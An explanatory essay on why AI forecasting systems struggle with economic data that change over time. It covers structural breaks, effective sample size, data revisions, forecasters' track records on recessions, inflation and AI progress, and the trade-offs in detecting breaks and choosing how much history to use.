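# Can data-hungry AI systems learn economic and social dynamics that change over time?

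## What would an AI have to learn about an economy, and how much data is there?

Economic forecasting means estimating the future values of quantities such as output, inflation and unemployment. Central banks set interest rates partly on these estimates, finance ministries build budgets on them, and firms use them when deciding whether to hire. For decades the estimates came from economists' judgement and fairly small statistical models. Researchers now also try neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and some have built AI systems that recommend or choose economic policies.

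An economy supplies limited data. Most countries publish one inflation figure a month and one full set of output figures a quarter, and the process that produces these figures changes as they accumulate. Wars, inventions, new laws and people's reactions to policy all change it, and sometimes people's reactions to forecasts do too. Much the same is true of other social quantities, such as birth rates.

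As of December 2026, the strongest AI models can prove theorems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software can confirm those proofs immediately. Nobody can check an economic forecast until the period it covers is over, and the events that would test it hardest come years apart. A lack of general ability is therefore no longer the most interesting explanation for a bad forecast. It is still unclear whether the data contain enough information, and whether the underlying process stays stable for long enough, for any learner to succeed.

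### A process that changes

Castle and Hendry's textbook *Modelling our Changing World* (2019) starts with the easy case, a stationary process. Its mean and variance stay the same over time, and the link between two observations depends only on how far apart in time they are, fading as the gap grows. In a stationary economy the dates of the data would not matter, so a statistician could use Victorian figures in place of figures from the 1990s.

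A nonstationary process is one whose statistical behaviour changes over time. Econometricians often use the word more narrowly, for a series that wanders because it accumulates shocks. For example, a household's bank balance this month is last month's balance plus whatever came in or went out, so an unexpected repair bill lowers every later balance. In symbols, y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is the new shock. If the shocks are independent with variance s², the variance of y(t) after t months is t × s², which grows without limit, and the series has no average to return to. Econometricians say such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on y(t−1) is exactly one.

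Wandering series can mislead both people and algorithms looking for patterns. Castle and Hendry report that two unrelated series of this kind will appear significantly correlated about 70% of the time, under a test that should give a false positive only 5% of the time. The standard remedy is to difference the data, which means modelling the month-to-month changes instead of the levels.

Differencing does not remove every kind of non-stationarity. In *All Change!*, Hendry and Pretis (2016) complain that their colleagues too often treat unit roots as the whole problem, and they use "wide-sense non-stationarity" for the general case. British real wages grew by about 0.7% a year before 1945 and about 1.8% a year afterwards, so the growth rate, which is already a difference, also changed. The general case is the one that causes trouble for AI, because differencing, which takes one line of code,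 does not correct for a change in how wages respond to prices.

A structural break is a lasting change in the relations or averages that a model has estimated. For example, the British birth rate fell steeply after the contraceptive pill arrived. A hospital planner who kept using the average from the early 1960s would have overestimated births every year and built too many maternity wards. Econometricians call this kind of break a location shift because the long-run average of a series changes. Other breaks change the relation between variables, such as inflation and unemployment, and are harder to see on a chart.

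A regime is a period in which policy rules and economic relations stay roughly constant, much like the period in which a railway timetable applies. A commuter who notes arrival times for a year can predict tomorrow's journey quite well, until the company issues a new timetable. The term is also used more broadly. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates changes of regime with an economy's moves into and out of recession. Under the narrower definition given first, a recession happens within a regime.

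### Nowcasts, forecasts and policy counterfactuals

People use the word "forecast" for three tasks that demand quite different knowledge.

A nowcast is an estimate of economic conditions in the current quarter or month, made before official figures appear. Because the period is already under way, some data are available, such as retail sales for the first month of a quarter and payrolls for the second. Nowcasting mostly means combining these early, partial indicators.

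A forecast under unchanged policy looks further ahead, for instance to where inflation will be in a year if the central bank keeps reacting to events as it has been. The standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts several series from their own and each other's recent values. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses a small system of inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate. Each variable has an equation containing the past values of all three, and the forecaster runs the system forward one step at a time. The forecaster doesn't need to know what causes what, but the method does require the regime to last.

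A policy counterfactual is a prediction of what would happen under a policy other than the one in force. A model that forecasts well can still get these counterfactuals wrong. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever its staff expect inflation to rise, and the staff are often right. The historical record will then show rate rises followed by higher inflation. A VAR can validly use that pattern to forecast inflation, but a minister who read it as cause and effect would conclude that cutting rates reduces inflation. Chen and Wang make the general point that predictive relevance is not the effect of an intervention, and that inferring the effect requires extra assumptions that the data alone do not provide.

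Castle and Hendry argue that a model is suitable for policy only if the relation between the policy instrument and the target is causal and its parameters stay the same when the policy changes. For example, a company might raise a price to earn more revenue. If the increase makes customers think less of the company, demand shifts, and sales can fall by more than the price rose. They add that the same model may not be best for testing a theory, forecasting and policy, especially when the data are nonstationary. So a system's good record in nowcasting is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a new tax.

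The AI systems that researchers have applied to these tasks differ in what they learn from. A time-series foundation model is a neural network pretrained on very many series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Google's TimesFM. It cuts a series into patches of 32 consecutive values, handles each patch roughly as a language model handles a word, and trains by predicting the values that come next. Given the history of a series outside its training data, it predicts how the series continues. Large language models train on text, and a user asks them for a forecast in words. They can draw on information from news reports and official statements that no table of figures contains, but their training text may also have included the outcome they are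 asked to forecast. Policy-choosing agents are programs that try out many policies, such as tax schedules, usually in a simulated economy, and keep those that score best. Every trial is a policy counterfactual, so these agents have to handle the hardest of the three tasks from the start.

### Counting the observations

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib, Tan and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard quarterly dataset for the United States. The dataset has seven variables: growth in output, consumption, investment and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. It runs from the third quarter of 1947 to the second quarter of 2025, giving 312 observations of each variable. That is 2,184 numbers in all, which would fit on a few printed pages.

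TimesFM, by contrast, trained on about 100 billion time points, or some 46 million for every number in that dataset. The version that Google released in August 2026 trained on more than a trillion, according to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026).

Hardly any of those points describe an economy. The real data in the first TimesFM corpus came mostly from Wikipedia page visits and web-search interest, and its makers added artificial series. It did include 24,000 quarterly series from M4, a public forecasting competition, but these contain only 2.2 million values, about 92 quarters per series and roughly 0.002% of the total. Das and colleagues partly corrected for this by drawing equally from hourly, daily, weekly and monthly groups of data during training. Even so, with monthly or coarser data the network received at most 64 values at a time, which for a quarterly series is 16 years. The trillion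 points behind TimesFM-3 are much the same. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) lists a public collection of benchmark series, Wikipedia page views, search queries, and synthetic and augmented series. A network can learn a good deal about trends, seasonal swings and sudden spikes from page views, but not what a central bank does when unemployment rises.

Statistical agencies publish thousands of economic variables, but adding more of them to a model doesn't make up the shortfall. *FRED-QD* (2021), a database for macroeconomic research, assembles 248 quarterly US series reaching back to 1959, but they all cover the same dates. A VAR with 248 variables and four quarters of history has 992 lag coefficients in each equation, and only about 270 quarters since 1959 are available to estimate them. Economists can shrink or combine the coefficients, which helps but doesn't add any recessions to the sample.

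Many users of forecasts care most about recessions. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the accepted record of when US recessions began and ended. Twelve have begun since the end of the Second World War, or thirteen if one counts the contraction of February to October 1945. The twelve lasted 124 months in total, ranging from two months in 2020 to eighteen in 2007–2009. Twelve examples would be few to learn from even if they were alike, and their causes include an oil shock, a banking collapse and a pandemic. Severe financial crises are rarer still. Recessions are also scarce in the data used for testing. The 31 quarters that Chib and colleagues set aside to evaluate their model, from late 2017 to mid-2025, contain only one.

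### Why 312 quarters can amount to 16

The count of 312 overstates how much data there is, because neighbouring quarters repeat much of the same information. If interest rates are high this quarter, they will very likely be high next quarter, so the second reading adds little to the first. Statisticians measure this persistence by the autocorrelation r, the correlation between one value and the next. It is zero for coin tosses and close to one for a series that changes slowly.

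Suppose someone wants the long-run average of a series. With n independent observations of variance s², the variance of the sample average is s²/n. Now let the observations be correlated, with the correlation fading as r, r², r³ and so on as they get further apart. Adding up all those correlations multiplies the variance of the average by approximately (1 + r)/(1 − r). The sample is then worth about as much as a smaller number of independent observations:

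effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With n = 312 and r = 0.9, this comes to 312 × 0.1/1.9, or about 16. If the series has a standard deviation of three percentage points, the standard error of its average is about 0.74 points. Treating all 312 observations as independent would give 0.17 points.

Measuring more often does not help. The same series recorded monthly would have 936 observations, but its month-to-month autocorrelation would be about 0.965 (the cube root of 0.9), and the formula again gives about 16. The result depends on how many times the series has had the chance to drift away from its average and come back, which increases only with more years of data. This is a large part of why the number of hourly and daily readings, even a trillion, is a poor guide to how much a model can learn about business cycles.

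The figure of 16 applies to estimates of the average, and estimates of other quantities can lose less information. Growth rates are also less persistent than levels: at r = 0.3, the 312 quarters are equivalent to about 168 independent observations. But the formula assumes that the process is stationary. If a location shift occurred halfway through the sample, only the later half bears directly on the present average, and 16 falls to 8.

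### Figures that change after publication

Even data about the recent past are uncertain. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, within weeks of a quarter's end, and revise it repeatedly as fuller records come in. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) reports that revisions to GDP growth, whether up or down, average more than one percentage point at an annual rate, which is large for an economy that typically grows by two or three per cent a year.

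Two examples come from the autumn of 2026. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), a September post on an economics blog, reports that a revision raised US second-quarter growth by 0.7 points. In the same release, a new price adjustment moved the estimate of real personal income excluding government transfers from below its January 2025 level to 1.6% above it. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the second release for the third quarter raised GDP growth by 0.9 points, to 4.2%, while a separate annual revision lowered the figures for industrial production.

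A forecaster who predicted 3.3% growth for that third quarter would have been exactly right on the first release and 0.9 points off on the second. Anyone testing a forecasting method therefore has to specify the data vintage, meaning the data as published on a given date, before later revisions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages, called ALFRED, for this purpose. A fair test of how a model would have done in 2007 uses the figures available then. Carriero and colleagues point out that using today's versions gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

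The dates of recessions also arrive late. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that its committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred, generally a number of months after the peak, to avoid major revisions. The committee has lately put the most weight on two measures, one of which is real personal income less transfers, the series that changed so much in September 2026. Someone who predicts a recession for the spring may have to wait until winter or longer to learn whether it began. Since 1945, business-cycle peaks have been 75 months apart on average.

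## How well have economists and their models forecast the economy?

AI systems that forecast the economy can be compared with professional forecasters, who have a poor record of predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It found 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which output fell. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast pointed to a fall in output in only five cases. The count rose to 14 by October, 84 by April of the recession year, and 118 by October of that year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes its own forecasts, predicted six of the recessions in April of the year before.

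Forecasters with this record were still right most of the time, because most years have no recession. The data cover 1,306 combinations of country and year, and someone who always predicted growth would have been right in the 1,153 where output did not fall. The professionals' forecasts, made in April of the year before, were right in 1,150. Judging an AI forecaster by its overall hit rate could therefore make it seem more skilled than it is.

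Forecasters also missed recessions far more often than they wrongly predicted them. An and colleagues count 148 recessions that private forecasters missed from that distance and only eight false alarms. One possible reason is reputation, since an economist who wrongly announces a recession may lose more than one who misses it along with everybody else. But forecasters also missed booms. In years when growth was unusually high for the country, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of that year. Fear of raising a false alarm about a recession can't explain those errors, but missing information or a reluctance to move far from the usual growth rate could.

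Andrew Brigden, an economist at the consultancy Fathom, found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). In An and colleagues' data, the IMF had projected just over half by that point. Brigden's sample included very small economies such as Nauru, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but neither gives much reason to expect a year's warning.

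### Beating a naive forecast of inflation

Inflation figures come out every month, so forecasters get far more practice predicting inflation than recessions. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared three groups of forecasts with the naive rule that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last. The forecasts were based on the Phillips curve, the relation in which low unemployment goes with rising inflation, and one group came from the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Over 15 years, none of the three groups was more accurate than the naive rule, and they were no more likely than a coin flip to predict a change in inflation correctly.

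Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, found that inflation had become "both harder and easier to forecast". They measure accuracy by the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. The table shows the RMSFE of forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. Stock and Watson report the first row, and the other two follow from their ratios of squared errors.

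| Method | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation's own recent changes | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Naive rule (same as last year) | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |

Every method became much more accurate because inflation became less volatile. The Phillips curve went from the best of the three in the volatile years to the worst in the stable ones, while the naive rule went from worst to best. The naive rule's small lead in the second period could be luck, given how few independent years there are. The Phillips curve's relative decline is harder to attribute to luck, since its squared errors went from 12% below those of the first method to 48% above.

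In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson tested 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to early 2008. They describe the Phillips curve's success as episodic, since it worsened forecasts in the mid-1990s and improved them later in the decade. If a forecaster learned that unemployment would jump by two percentage points next quarter, the formal evidence would support ignoring this when forecasting inflation. Stock and Watson suspect that a practising forecaster would lower the forecast anyway, and they think there may be good reasons to do so. Any method, including a neural network, may forecast well over a decade because it happens to suit the conditions of that decade.

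### Does good policy hide the forecasters' skill?

Forecasters have a respectable defence, which *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) credits to McLeay and Tenreyro. If policymakers succeed in removing the predictable part of inflation, statistical models will fail to predict inflation.

Suppose that inflation next year equals 2 + 0.5x − m + e, where x is the amount by which the economy is overheating, m is the amount by which the central bank tightens policy, and e is a shock nobody can foresee. A central bank that wants 2% inflation will set m equal to 0.5x, so the two terms cancel and inflation comes out at 2 + e. A statistician who studies the results will find no link between overheating and later inflation, although the central bank relies on that link every time it sets policy.

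If this explains the record, the remaining errors should be small and unpredictable. The evidence on size fits quite well. Stock and Watson split inflation into a lasting component and temporary noise. The typical shock to the lasting component fell from nearly 1.5 percentage points in the 1970s and early 1980s to less than 0.2 after 1990, while the noise stayed about the same. Monetary policy is the obvious candidate for the cause, since it mainly affects lasting inflation. But Stock and Watson do not claim to have shown this, and they mention other possible causes, including changes in the structure of the economy, deeper financial markets and a different mix of shocks.

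Forecasters have not always used all the information available to them. Rossi's charts show that Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters both predicted too little inflation through the 1970s, and then too much for two decades after 1980. When errors keep the same sign for that long, a forecaster could have reduced them by looking at past misses. An and colleagues found a similar pattern in growth forecasts. When private forecasters cut a country's growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to cut it by roughly another 0.35 points by the following October. If the first cut had used all the available information, the next revision would have been as likely to go up as down. In recession years, however, this carry-over was too small to distinguish from zero, so slow revising does not by itself explain why forecasters miss recessions.

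Good policy probably explains a fair part of the poor record on inflation after 1984, but much less of the record on recessions. Governments may prevent the downturns they see coming, so that only the unforeseen ones happen. In that case, the score of five out of 153 understates forecasters' ability. But private forecasters still missed 69 recessions in April of the recession year. By then some data for the year already existed, and because policy works with a delay, it could have done little to change the year's result.

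### Three episodes

Individual forecasts can miss by much more than the average. The first row below comes from *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), in which an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reviews its staff's forecasts. The other rows compare central banks' published projections with the official figures.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
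| New York Fed staff, October 2007: US growth during 2008 | 2.6% | −3.3% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers, December 2021: US inflation during 2022 | 2.6% | nearly 6% |
| European Central Bank staff, December 2021: euro-area inflation in 2022 | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Bank of England, November 2021: peak of UK inflation | about 5% | 11.1% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers, December 2022: US growth during 2023 | 0.5% | about 3% |

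The 2008 miss came after two decades of mild fluctuations that economists call the Great Moderation. Based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, the New York Fed's staff could expect growth to land within 1.3 percentage points of their forecast 70% of the time, but in 2008 they missed by 5.9 points. Part of that gap appeared only later, when revisions turned a slight fall in 2008 output into a much steeper one. Potter considers unemployment a cleaner test because statisticians barely revise it. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points too low, a difference of more than six million people out of work.

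If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a miss of that size would be about six standard deviations, which should practically never happen. Potter calls the bell-curve assumption erroneous, but the staff's more serious failure was misjudging how wrong they could be. Until the autumn of 2008, they gave a recession that deep less than a 15% chance. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure how much the preceding calm had made such a recession look nearly impossible. The economist Robert Barro reached roughly even odds by adding evidence from outside that calm period on what had happened in other countries after comparable stock market crashes.

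In November 2008 the Queen asked about the financial crisis, "Why did nobody notice it?" The New York Fed (2019) quoted her in a speech and conceded that there had been many signals. Potter lists some that the staff misjudged, including house prices and new kinds of mortgage. But choosing the right signals in advance was not easy. Rossi cites work by Ng and Wright showing that the indicators that would have helped in 2008 differed from those that help in normal times. A model that selects its inputs by their past performance would have selected the wrong ones.

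The same forecasters did respectably before and after the crisis. According to Rossi, Federal Reserve and private growth forecasts were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, and Potter found the New York Fed's forecasts for 2010 quite accurate. Inflation forecasts held up even during the crisis, as Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, argues in *But What About Inflation?*. Central banks also commonly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead under random shocks. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that the New York Fed's DSGE model matched private forecasters after the recession and beat the median projection of the Federal Reserve's own policymakers on growth.

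Central banks got their inflation forecasts wrong in 2021. They had expected prices to settle once economies reopened after the pandemic, but supply chains stayed blocked, and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharply raised energy prices. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank at first treated the spike as temporary, probably because it relied too heavily on "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting inflation to return to target.

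The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's accuracy with that of six other central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. The Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, and the other banks' forecasts had worsened about as much. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable", given the shocks.

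Central banks whose forecasts all miss in the same direction may have suffered the same unforeseeable shock, or they may share the same faulty assumptions, and the size of their errors is not enough to tell which. Bernanke allows for both. One way to tell them apart is to rerun the old forecast with actual energy prices. Any error that remains came from the model or the forecasters' judgement. Bernanke recommended that the Bank do this kind of exercise regularly and that its staff flag errors that can't be explained by surprises in energy prices and similar inputs.

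Bernanke was blunter about the Bank's tools, saying that some software was out of date and that its main model, COMPASS, had "significant shortcomings" and needed replacing or at least a thorough overhaul. The staff also tended to start each forecast from the last one and adjust it slightly, using judgement to cover problems in the model. Bernanke warned that this can make them slower to notice that the economy has changed. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the report and said that beneath its diplomatic language it exposed "deep-seated failings". *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) collected responses from other Bank watchers, including Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who called the report a "huge missed opportunity".

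After central banks raised interest rates steeply to bring down inflation, many economists expected a US recession in 2023. In October 2022, economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average, and a Bloomberg Economics model put it at 100%. There was no recession, and the economy grew by about 3% while unemployment stayed below 4%. This outcome proved the model's forecast wrong, but a single year can't show whether 63% was a reasonable estimate. An and colleagues' definition would not count this episode as a false alarm, because typical growth forecasts for 2023 were low but above zero. Their count of eight false alarms therefore understates how often forecasters worry about recessions that don't happen.

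The IMF had forecast world growth of 3.3% for 2025. In April, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the IMF cut its forecast to 2.8%, but by October the forecast was back up to 3.2%. The tariffs had turned out lower than first announced, and firms had rushed to buy goods before they took effect.

### Forecasting AI itself

Since early 2025 forecasters have also had to predict AI, an unusually fast-changing part of the economy. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. They expected the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario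 that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

AI experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters', but they still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94% by September.

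Some forecasts about AI were too high. OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, according to an October report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), and Todd's own guess of $225 billion for the leading companies combined may prove too high. The same site's scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true. The scorecard collects the most prominent public claims, which tend to be bold, whereas Todd drew mostly on panels and surveys. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

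Replacing the human forecasters with AI would not obviously have helped either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in performance between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on a broad set of questions, though the professionals had clearly won a year earlier.

Todd attributes the early misses to a problem that inflation forecasters also face, which is telling a lasting change from a temporary one. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell from a few months of data whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put the forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the forecasts were too low. By the end of 2025 Todd had stopped doing this, and the forecasts made after that were more accurate.

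## Why do forecasts fail when the economy shifts?

Forecasters of inflation and AI both struggled to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. Econometricians have worked out in some detail what happens when forecasters mistake one for the other. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) ask which kinds of change harm forecasts most. They assume that the economy shifts without warning, the data contain errors, and the models are wrong in unknown ways.

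"Forecast failure" here has a narrow meaning. It occurs when forecasts turn out significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data had led its users to expect. A forecast of share prices can be far off without failing in this sense, because the model never fitted share prices well. This definition rules out several common explanations, including missing variables and imprecise estimates. Both make forecasts worse, but they also make the model fit past data worse, so its users already expect larger errors.

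Clements and Hendry conclude that location shifts, which move a series' long-run average, are the main cause of forecast failure. They showed this with a simulated economy of two variables, each depending on last period's values of both. They changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks, but kept the long-run averages the same. The new series looked almost identical to the old one. When they moved only the averages by just three standard deviations, the series jumped to a clearly different level.

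The simulation separates changes that usually occur together. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) accept in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that parameters are unlikely to change one at a time in practice. If y(t) = a + b × y(t−1) plus a shock, where b is the feedback from the previous value, the long-run average is a/(1 − b). With a = 1, raising b from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the average from 2 to 4, so the change in feedback also causes a location shift. Changes in feedback can therefore do considerable harm to forecasts, mostly by moving the average.

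### Why the errors persist

Suppose inflation has a long-run average of 2% and closes half of any gap from that average each quarter. A forecaster has estimated this correctly, so the forecast for next quarter is 2% plus half the current gap. Then the average rises to 6%, and the forecaster does not notice. The table leaves out random shocks.

| Quarters after the shift | Inflation | Old model's forecast | Error | "Same as last quarter" | Error |
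|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

The old model is wrong by (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2 points every quarter, for as long as the forecaster keeps using it. New data don't help, because the model treats every reading above 2% as a temporary departure and predicts a return to the old average. The error is larger for forecasts further ahead, because the model predicts a fuller return, and it reaches (1 − 0.5⁴) × 4 = 3.75 points at four quarters. The naive rule starts with the same 2-point error, but its error nearly disappears within a year.

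This helps to explain why naive rules do so well in forecasting contests. Hendry points out in *Seeing into the Future* that in a stationary world, models containing the relevant causes provably forecast better than models without them. The proof does not hold when there are location shifts. The forecaster in the example knew the process perfectly until it changed, but still forecast less accurately than a rule that used no economics. Clements and Hendry find the same weakness in most standard tools, including ordinary regressions, VARs and DSGE models.

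In 1984, after a change in the law, British banks began paying interest on current accounts, and people kept more money in them. Clements and Hendry used a model of the money stock, estimated on data from 1964 to mid-1985, to forecast the next four years one quarter at a time. The model had passed the usual statistical checks, and its equation for money had been stable for almost a decade. Yet it predicted falls in the real money stock during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes lay outside the 95% range around the forecasts. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* argues more generally that unanticipated shifts like this, not the Lucas critique (the argument that relations in past data change when policy does), explain why econometric models break down.

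### Finding a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow popularised a simple test for a break at a known date. The statistician fits the model separately to the data before and after that date, then checks whether the two fits together match the data better than a single fit does, by more than chance would explain.

Usually nobody knows the date of a break. The statistician can test every possible date and keep the strongest result, but testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold for significance has to rise. *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (Stock, 2004) gives the thresholds for a single coefficient. With a known date, a test statistic above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, the threshold is 2.95. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks,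 their method finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error, then tests whether adding another break would improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

Breaks are common. *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (Stock and Watson, working paper 1994, journal version 1996) tested the stability of the 5,700 forecasting relations between pairs of 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993. If every relation had been stable, a test at the 10% level would have wrongly rejected stability in about 570 of them. One of the paper's tests rejected it in more than 70%, or about 4,000. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75, after the first oil shock, and 1980–81, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

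Stock and Watson's tests best suited to detecting changes in the intercept rarely found any, which led them to suggest that such changes were not a major feature of these data. This finding fits poorly with the emphasis on location shifts. But they had already differenced most of the series, which turns a lasting jump in level into a single unusual value, so the result is little evidence about shifts in levels. It does suggest that shifts in average growth rates were less common, or at least harder to detect, than changes in how one variable predicts another.

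A break in a model's coefficients also need not change the accuracy of its forecasts. In Rossi's example, y = b × x + e, and the forecaster ignores x. The expected squared error is the variance of e plus b² times the variance of x. If b rises while e becomes less volatile, accuracy can stay the same. Accuracy can also worsen while b stays constant, if x becomes more volatile. Rossi advises forecasters to monitor forecast accuracy directly instead of testing the coefficients.

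### How long detection takes

All these tests are backward-looking. A search over the middle 70% of the sample leaves out the latest 15%. In data from 1959 to 2002, that excludes the last six and a half years, which a forecaster in 2002 would most want to check.

A shift in the average is hard to detect quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the old average is known precisely from a long history, the shift has size m, and each new observation has independent noise with standard deviation s. After k observations, the test statistic is about m√k/s, which reaches the detection threshold of 2.95 when k = (2.95s/m)². With quarterly data, a shift of size s takes about nine quarters to detect, and a shift half that size takes about 35. Persistent series take longer still, because each new observation adds less information.

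Some methods react faster to a shift. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry infer that a trend has changed when forecast errors keep growing in the same direction, so even this method needs several bad forecasts before it can react.

Changes in volatility can go unnoticed for even longer. According to Stock, the standard deviation of annual US growth fell from 2.6% in the 1980s to 1.5% between 1990 and 2001, and researchers now date the change to the mid-1980s. The two papers that identified it came out in 1999 and 2000. Part of the delay may have been because few people were looking. A dedicated monitoring system might have found the change sooner, but not in 1985, when it would have had only a few calm quarters of data.

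The first observation after a shift is especially hard to interpret. Castle and colleagues point out that one strange figure at the end of a series could be the start of a shift or an error that the statistical agency will later correct. The forecaster should follow the figure if the economy has changed, but discount it if it is an error.

### How much history to use

Breaks suggest discarding old data, but estimates from a short history are noisy. The best compromise follows from a little algebra.

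Suppose a forecaster wants to know the current average of a series. Each observation equals the average at that time plus independent noise with standard deviation s, and the average drifts steadily by d per period. The forecaster takes the mean of the last w observations, which has two sources of error:

- Noise contributes a variance of s²/w, which shrinks as the window grows.
- The typical observation in the window is about w/2 periods old, so the mean lags behind the current average by about dw/2. Squaring this gives d²w²/4, which increases as the window grows.

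The expected squared error is therefore about

s²/w + d²w²/4

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −s²/w² + d²w/2 = 0, so the best window is

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 2 and d = 0.1, the best number of observations is the cube root of 800, or about nine. The typical error in the estimated average is then 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for 20 observations and 2.0 for 40. A forecaster with ten years of quarterly data would therefore do better to use only the most recent nine quarters or so.

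How many recent observations a forecaster should average depends heavily on how the true mean moves. If it wanders at random, with steps of typical size d = 0.1, some of the movements cancel out. The squared error from drift over a window of w observations is then about d²w/3. With noise of standard deviation s = 2, the best window is √3 × s/d, or about 35 observations. Suppose instead that the mean jumped by 1 point four quarters ago, with the same noise. Using only the four new observations gives an expected squared error of 4/4 = 1. Adding the four quarters from before the jump gives 4/8 + 0.5² = 0.75, because the old data reduce the error from noise by 0.5 and add only 0.25 from bias. Even a forecaster who knows the exact date of a break can therefore sometimes do better by including data from before it.

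Computer scientists face the same trade-off when they study learning from drifting distributions. Consider a learner that sorts quarters into those that precede a recession and those that don't. Let v be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of its set of possible rules, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Let D be the most by which the probability of any event can change from one period to the next. If the learner uses the last w periods, its error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the set by an amount of the order of

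√(v/w) + wD

The two terms balance when w is about (v/D²)^(1/3), which makes the excess error about (vD)^(1/3). Theorists proved in the 1990s that no learner can guarantee a smaller excess against every drift of that speed, except by a constant factor. With v = 10 and D = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the excess is about 0.22, or 22 extra mistakes in every hundred cases. Because the excess grows with the cube root of D, the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve it. The typical error of the moving average above, at its best window, grows with d in the same way.

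The bound does not depend on the learner's computing power or the length of its stored history, because data past a certain age no longer describe current conditions. This is a worst-case bound, so a learner with good reason to expect a particular kind of drift, such as a straight-line trend, can model the drift and do better.

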